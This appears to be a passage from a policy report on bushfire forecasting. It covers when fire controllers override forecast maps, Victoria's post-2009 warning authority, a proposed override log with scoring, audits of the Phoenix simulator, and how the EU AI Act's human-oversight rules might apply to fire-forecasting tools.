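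Instructions alone often fail. As Hurricane Ike approached the Gulf Coast in 2008, 40 per cent of residents ignored mandatory evacuation orders that warned of "certain death". When Hurricane Sandy threatened New York in 2012, only a third of interviewees from the city's lowest-lying zone had left. LeClerc cites these figures as evidence against relying on advice, but they are weak evidence for adding a probability, because nobody knows how many people would have left if given one.

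Showing the uncertainty also helps people who need different amounts of time to leave. A household with horses or an elderly relative, for example, can use an arrival time to leave before its neighbours. People who know that a forecast might change also have less reason to distrust the agency when it does. When the warning for Barongarook was reversed in 2026, residents had not been told that the forecast might change.

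The Western Australian survey partly compares the two approaches. Among people whose star was outside the marked area, those who saw a warning map with its full written message rated their risk at 5.13 out of 7 and were the least likely to plan to leave for a safer place. Those who saw a comparable prediction map without a message rated their risk at 5.74 or 5.85, depending on whether the map showed an evacuation route. The message would spare people a needless journey if the fire stayed within the warning area, but would falsely reassure them if it spread beyond the boundary. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the message from that of the map, because the two groups saw different maps.

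The best evidence is the road-salting result, in which advice and a probability together worked better than either alone. For warnings sent early enough to be read properly, this favours giving an instruction first, then the expected arrival time, the chance that the fire will come and the time of the next update. Including the probability is more doubtful when people are told to leave at a chance of 2 to 5 per cent, because the low number might persuade them to ignore the advice. An experiment could test this by giving people in fire-prone towns the same low-probability warning with and without the number, and counting how many choose to leave while the road is still safe.

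## Who has the authority to override, and how overrides are checked

A controller may understand a forecast and its uncertainty and still lack the authority to act on it. On Black Saturday the officers at Kangaroo Ground held back an accurate warning for more than two hours because another centre controlled the fire. Victoria has since changed who is responsible for warnings. Finding out whether officers who depart from a forecast are usually right has proved harder, in Victoria and elsewhere.

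### Victoria's chain of command after 2009

In October 2010 Victoria appointed Neil Comrie, a former chief commissioner of Victoria Police, to monitor how it carried out the Royal Commission's recommendations. Comrie's *Final Report* (2012) describes a new post, the Fire Services Commissioner, who took overall control of major fires from December 2010 and ran the State Control Centre in Melbourne. Comrie considered the new post the most important single remedy for the disjointed arrangements of 2009.

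Parliament also gave the Fire Services Commissioner a legal duty to issue warnings. Australian Emergency Law's legal commentary *Emergency Management Act 2013 (Vic)* (2014) explains that a later Act kept the duty but replaced the post with an Emergency Management Commissioner. For a major fire, this new commissioner appoints a State Response Controller and can direct that person. Before the change, the head of the police coordinated the response to emergencies and could direct even the Fire Services Commissioner. According to Emergency Management Victoria's *Emergency Management Commissioner*, the new commissioner also endorses the people qualified to act as controllers and keeps a current list of them.

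In 2009 only a fire's own controller could authorise a warning. Today, if the centre controlling a fire issues no warning, someone at state level has a legal duty to see that people are warned. The commentary mentions no such duty for a neighbouring control centre, so an officer in Lawrence's position would probably still have to reach the state centre by telephone.

Other changes addressed particular failures at Kilmore:

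| Failure in 2009 | Change by 2012 |
|---|---|
| No full team was in place | High-risk locations must have a full team ready by 10 am on days of the highest fire danger, and at least eight people on Extreme days |
| An officer without the right qualifications took control | Both fire agencies use one process to accredit controllers for the largest fires |
| The information officer worked apart from the team, without a computer | The information unit reports directly to the controller |
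| Nobody connected predictions with warnings | A deputy controller's duties can include both |
| Other offices could not open the prediction maps | Both agencies use one mapping system for joint fires, with an improved Phoenix tool |

The state also began a mentoring programme for fire behaviour analysts in December 2011. It did not put an analyst in every incident team, so most controllers still depend on a central group.

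The summers before Comrie reported were mild, so these reforms were little tested. The only major fire of 2010–11, at Tostaree in eastern Victoria, burned 11,365 hectares and destroyed two houses. Reviewers found that the controllers had followed the new rules, but that some staff were confused about how the senior positions related to each other. Warnings also varied in timeliness and clarity between channels.

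The January 2026 fires made it much harder to check warnings against forecast maps. The 291 warnings issued on 9 January averaged one every five minutes, too many for a state controller to compare each one with a map. A computer could do part of this work by listing every town that is inside a forecast fire area and has no current warning. The Royal Commission wanted the chief officers to make the comparison by hand.

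An agency could go further and authorise some warnings in advance. The Commission recommended a similar arrangement for aircraft, which would leave for fires in high-risk areas without waiting for a controller's request. If an automatic map predicted that fire would reach a town within two hours, a warning could go out unless an officer stopped it, and the system could record each time an officer did so. But the first automatic map often relies on a caller's guess about where the fire started, so a person would still need to check the ignition point.

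### When the record follows the decision

The U.S. federal decision support system, WFDSS, already records decisions about fires. Neale and colleagues explain that its designers intended it to show managers the trade-offs between strategies before they chose one. Federal policy requires managers to use formal decision support for long-lasting fires, so the record covers many of the largest fires.

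Rapp, Rabung and colleagues (2020), in *Wildfire decision support tools*, interviewed 27 American fire managers and specialists and found that managers mostly use the Wildland Fire Decision Support System (WFDSS) to document or justify choices they have already made. Fire weather and fire behaviour models mattered to the interviewees, particularly for planning operations and communicating within the incident team, but Rapp and colleagues concluded that the models "do not dictate decisions".

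Managers can have honest reasons for writing up a decision afterwards. A manager who has 20 minutes to place crews will place them first and complete the forms in the evening. But those forms can be unreliable for counting overrides. Suppose a manager has decided to hold a fire at a ridge, and each simulator run, with a slightly different wind or ignition point, has a 30 per cent chance of showing the fire stopping there. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of three runs agrees with the manager is 1 − 0.7³, or 66 per cent. With five runs it is 83 per cent. If the manager attaches only the run that agrees, the manager will appear to have followed the forecast, although most of the runs did not show the fire stopping at the ridge.

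Twenty-seven interviews cannot show how often managers decide before running a forecast, and the percentages above are invented. But the problem would affect any record that people complete after the event with only the forecasts they choose to attach. The software could help by saving every run and recording its time. If crews had their orders at 14:10 and the first run was at 16:30, a reviewer would know that the forecast played no part in the decision.

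Researchers know little about whether wildfire decision support tools improve decisions. A review, *Wildfire decision support tools: barriers, facilitators, and future directions for effectiveness*, found that most studies had examined how people use the tools and what stops people from using them, while comparatively few had examined the quality of the resulting decisions.

### A log that takes half a minute

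An override becomes checkable if someone writes down four things before the outcome is known:

- the time
- the forecast version, meaning the simulator, the run and the weather forecast it used
- the decision, with the officer's own expected arrival time if it differs from the map's
- the reason, in one line

For example, a controller at 15:10 might set aside run 3, made with the 14:00 weather forecast, and warn a town that the map shows as safe. The entry could give the reason as "crew reports established spot fire 2 km past mapped edge". Someone else in the room can write this while the controller gives the order. Writing it takes about 30 seconds, and a fire as fast as the one at Natimuk travels about 100 metres in that time. When that is too long, the order should go out first and the entry can follow a few minutes later.

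Officers do not need to log a decision to follow the forecast, as long as the software keeps every map and records who opened it. Those access records would let reviewers distinguish an officer who agreed with a map from one who never saw it, as happened at Kilmore.

After the fire, an analyst compares the forecast and the override with what happened. Suppose the map showed fire reaching a town at 18:00, the controller expected it at 16:00, and it arrived at 16:40. The map was 80 minutes late and the controller 40 minutes early, so the override halved the error. The direction of the error also matters, because residents relying on the map would have had 80 minutes less than they expected, while those relying on the controller's estimate would have had 40 minutes to spare.

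Judging warnings by whether the fire came would give the wrong answer. The following table uses the earlier costs of 1 unit for a warning and 50 for the loss it prevents, which give a threshold of 2 per cent.

| | 100 overrides towards caution | 100 overrides towards reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| What the officers did | Warned towns that the forecast showed as safe | Withheld warnings from towns that the forecast showed in danger |
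| Towns the fire reached | 3 | 3 |
| Cost of warnings | 100 spent | 100 saved |
| Loss from fire | 150 avoided | 150 suffered |
| Result compared with following the forecast | 50 better | 50 worse |

An agency that scored its officers by the share of correct predictions would reward those who did harm. Those officers were right about 97 towns, while the cautious officers were wrong about 97 towns but still made good decisions as a group.

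A hundred cases are also too few to settle this. If the true rate in the cautious group were 1 per cent, too low to justify the warnings, chance alone would produce three or more burnt towns about 8 per cent of the time. Arrival times and fire positions are more informative, because almost every fire provides some. If overrides were closer to the truth than the map 60 per cent of the time, an agency would need roughly 190 overrides to be reasonably sure the advantage was real. If they were closer 70 per cent of the time, it would need about 50.

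These numbers are achievable. Analysts in New South Wales made more than 4,500 predictions in the 2019–20 season, so if officers had overridden one in 20, the state would have had more than 225 cases. However, overrides made on the same afternoon share the same weather, so there would be fewer independent cases, and agencies would do better to pool their logs.

For decades, weather services have compared models' forecasts and forecasters' changed versions with the weather that followed. Novak and colleagues could measure what forecasters at the US Weather Prediction Center added because records of all three existed.

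Fire forecasts are harder to score than rain forecasts because crews can stop a fire. The log should therefore note where crews held the fire, so that the analyst can compare predicted and actual positions only up to that point. Scoring also requires knowing where the fire was at each hour. Comrie reported that when Victoria tested four airborne mapping systems in 2011, their accuracy and reliability were a concern, and most infrared cameras available in Australia did not suit intense fires. In the United States, FireGuard's frequent maps now supply much of what a scorer would need.

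No fire agency appears to routinely score overrides against forecasts. Researchers score simulators, and inquiries examine a few bad days. Victoria's agencies agreed in 2011 on a system for reviewing the performance of their most senior incident controllers, but they had little chance to use it because there were so few fires. The state also sent a team to review controllers at a chemical leak and a flood. Reviews of this kind assess how well a controller ran the response, but they do not measure how often the controller's reading of a fire was more accurate than the forecast map.

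The Fire Services Commissioner suggested trying out the performance reviews on planned burns, which agencies light in mild weather to reduce fuel. Agencies could start keeping override logs there too. Victorian agencies completed 345 planned burns in 2023–24 and 270 the next year, and staff watch each one closely. Agencies would learn little about extreme fires from the scores, but officers would get used to making the entries before they had to do so in an emergency.

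Fear of blame is the greatest threat to an honest override log. If officers expect the log to be used against them, some will stop overriding, and others will record the most defensible reason instead of the true one. Comrie held that operational reviews are meant to find good and bad practice, not to apportion blame. An agency could apply this by scoring entries together after each season, without names. It could not promise officers that their entries would stay secret, because a royal commission can demand the originals.

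### Who checks the simulators

The same log would let agencies test the simulators, which nobody currently checks against an agreed standard. The 2025 study of Australian simulator users could not find one benchmark that suited every user and situation, but an agency can still publish its simulator's past errors. Cardil's figures for California, separated by vegetation type, would already help an analyst more than a pass mark would.

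Users' satisfaction cannot replace such scores. In 2020, 77 per cent of the officers Neale and colleagues surveyed agreed that the predictions they received were accurate enough for their needs, but few of them would have had any scores to base this on.

The closest thing to an outside check in Australia is the Victorian Auditor-General's Office (VAGO), which is independent of the fire agencies. It examined how they reduce bushfire risk in 2020, and in June 2026 it reviewed what they had done since. VAGO's *Follow-up* (2026) focuses on Phoenix, which the state uses to simulate thousands of fires and estimate how far fuel reduction lowers the danger to people and houses.

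Phoenix's fuel inputs come from fuel accumulation curves, which estimate how hazardous each vegetation type becomes in the years after a fire. The department responsible for public land uses 180 curves, three for each of 60 vegetation types, covering surface fuel, raised fuel and bark. Since 2020 it has checked or updated the curves for four of the 60 types. At that pace the other 56 would take more than 80 years, although a working group set up in 2024 now decides which to check first.

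VAGO concluded that the department cannot vouch for the accuracy of Phoenix's simulations. The department acknowledges that its inputs and models are uncertain, but it publishes no margins of error for its risk estimates.

The audits concern planning, not live forecasts. VAGO's 2020 audit, *Reducing Bushfire Risks*, states that it did not examine frontline response. But a map made during a fire also depends on a fuel estimate, and if that estimate comes from the same curves, the same doubt applies. An analyst who can get a crew to describe the fuel ahead of the fire should give that description more weight than the curve's estimate.

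The department's risk estimates also leave out many small or narrow treatments, such as slashed roadsides and rail corridors. If a live map also omits a recently slashed strip, a local officer knows something the simulator does not account for. That might justify expecting slower spread in mild weather, but it would be a weak reason to withhold a warning on a severe day, when embers can easily cross a roadside strip.

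Fuel assessments are no more reliable, because assessors judge fuel by eye and regions do so differently. The department is testing laser scanners that measure vegetation from the ground, and a related research project should finish in 2028. The department only partly accepted VAGO's recommendation on improving these assessments.

The follow-up also found that both agencies had overstated their progress. The department had reported completing eight of the recommendations that VAGO examined, but the evidence supported only six. The Country Fire Authority had reported completing five but had completed only four of them. The only action on VAGO's list that the department had not even partly completed concerned bushfire risk modelling. Someone outside the agency should therefore score a sample of any override log.

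### AI tools and the law on human oversight

Agencies are adopting machine-learning tools before anyone has settled how to check the older programs. Victoria tested smoke-detecting cameras on its fire towers, and Canada has trained a fast model to imitate one of its planning simulators. An operator can easily override a camera alert by looking at the picture and dismissing it. But when the software misses a fire, nobody gets an alert to question. In flight simulations, people with automated aids overlooked this kind of error.

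Learned models also need a stricter log. An agency can retrain one overnight, and the same weather and fuel then produce a different map, so each entry must identify the exact version of the model. Neale and colleagues note that officers trust analysts they have met, and worry that more automation may make those meetings less frequent. A controller who doubts a map would then have no analyst they know to call.

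The most detailed law on overseeing such tools is the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024. Article 14 requires providers of systems classed as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its results, disregard or reverse them, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of the danger of automation bias, defined as "automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

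The EU AI Act's requirement on awareness of automation bias is modest, because an officer who knows about the bias can still accept a wrong forecast. The Act also requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, which would preserve the forecast, but article 14 does not require officers to record why they departed from it. An agency could therefore comply fully and still not know whether its officers' overrides had helped.

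Whether the Act's high-risk duties cover fire forecasting depends on the tool and its use:

| Tool | Likely position under the Act |
|---|---|
| A simulator that only applies fixed equations, such as FARSITE | Probably not an AI system in the Act's sense |
| A learned model that maps where a fire will spread | An AI system, but the list of high-risk uses does not name fire forecasting |
| A system that decides which fire gets crews first | High-risk, because the list names setting priorities for sending emergency services, including firefighters |

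Article 14 therefore probably does not apply to a learned map used to advise an analyst, but it could apply to the same model once an agency connects it to software that ranks fires for dispatch. Agencies that make this connection over several upgrades may not notice when their legal position changes.

The EU AI Act binds agencies in fire-prone countries such as Greece, Portugal and Spain. It binds agencies in Australia, Canada or the United States only if a system's output is used in the EU. The adopted text set 2 August 2026 as the start date for duties on listed high-risk uses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so an agency planning to buy a dispatch system will need to check which date the amended text sets.
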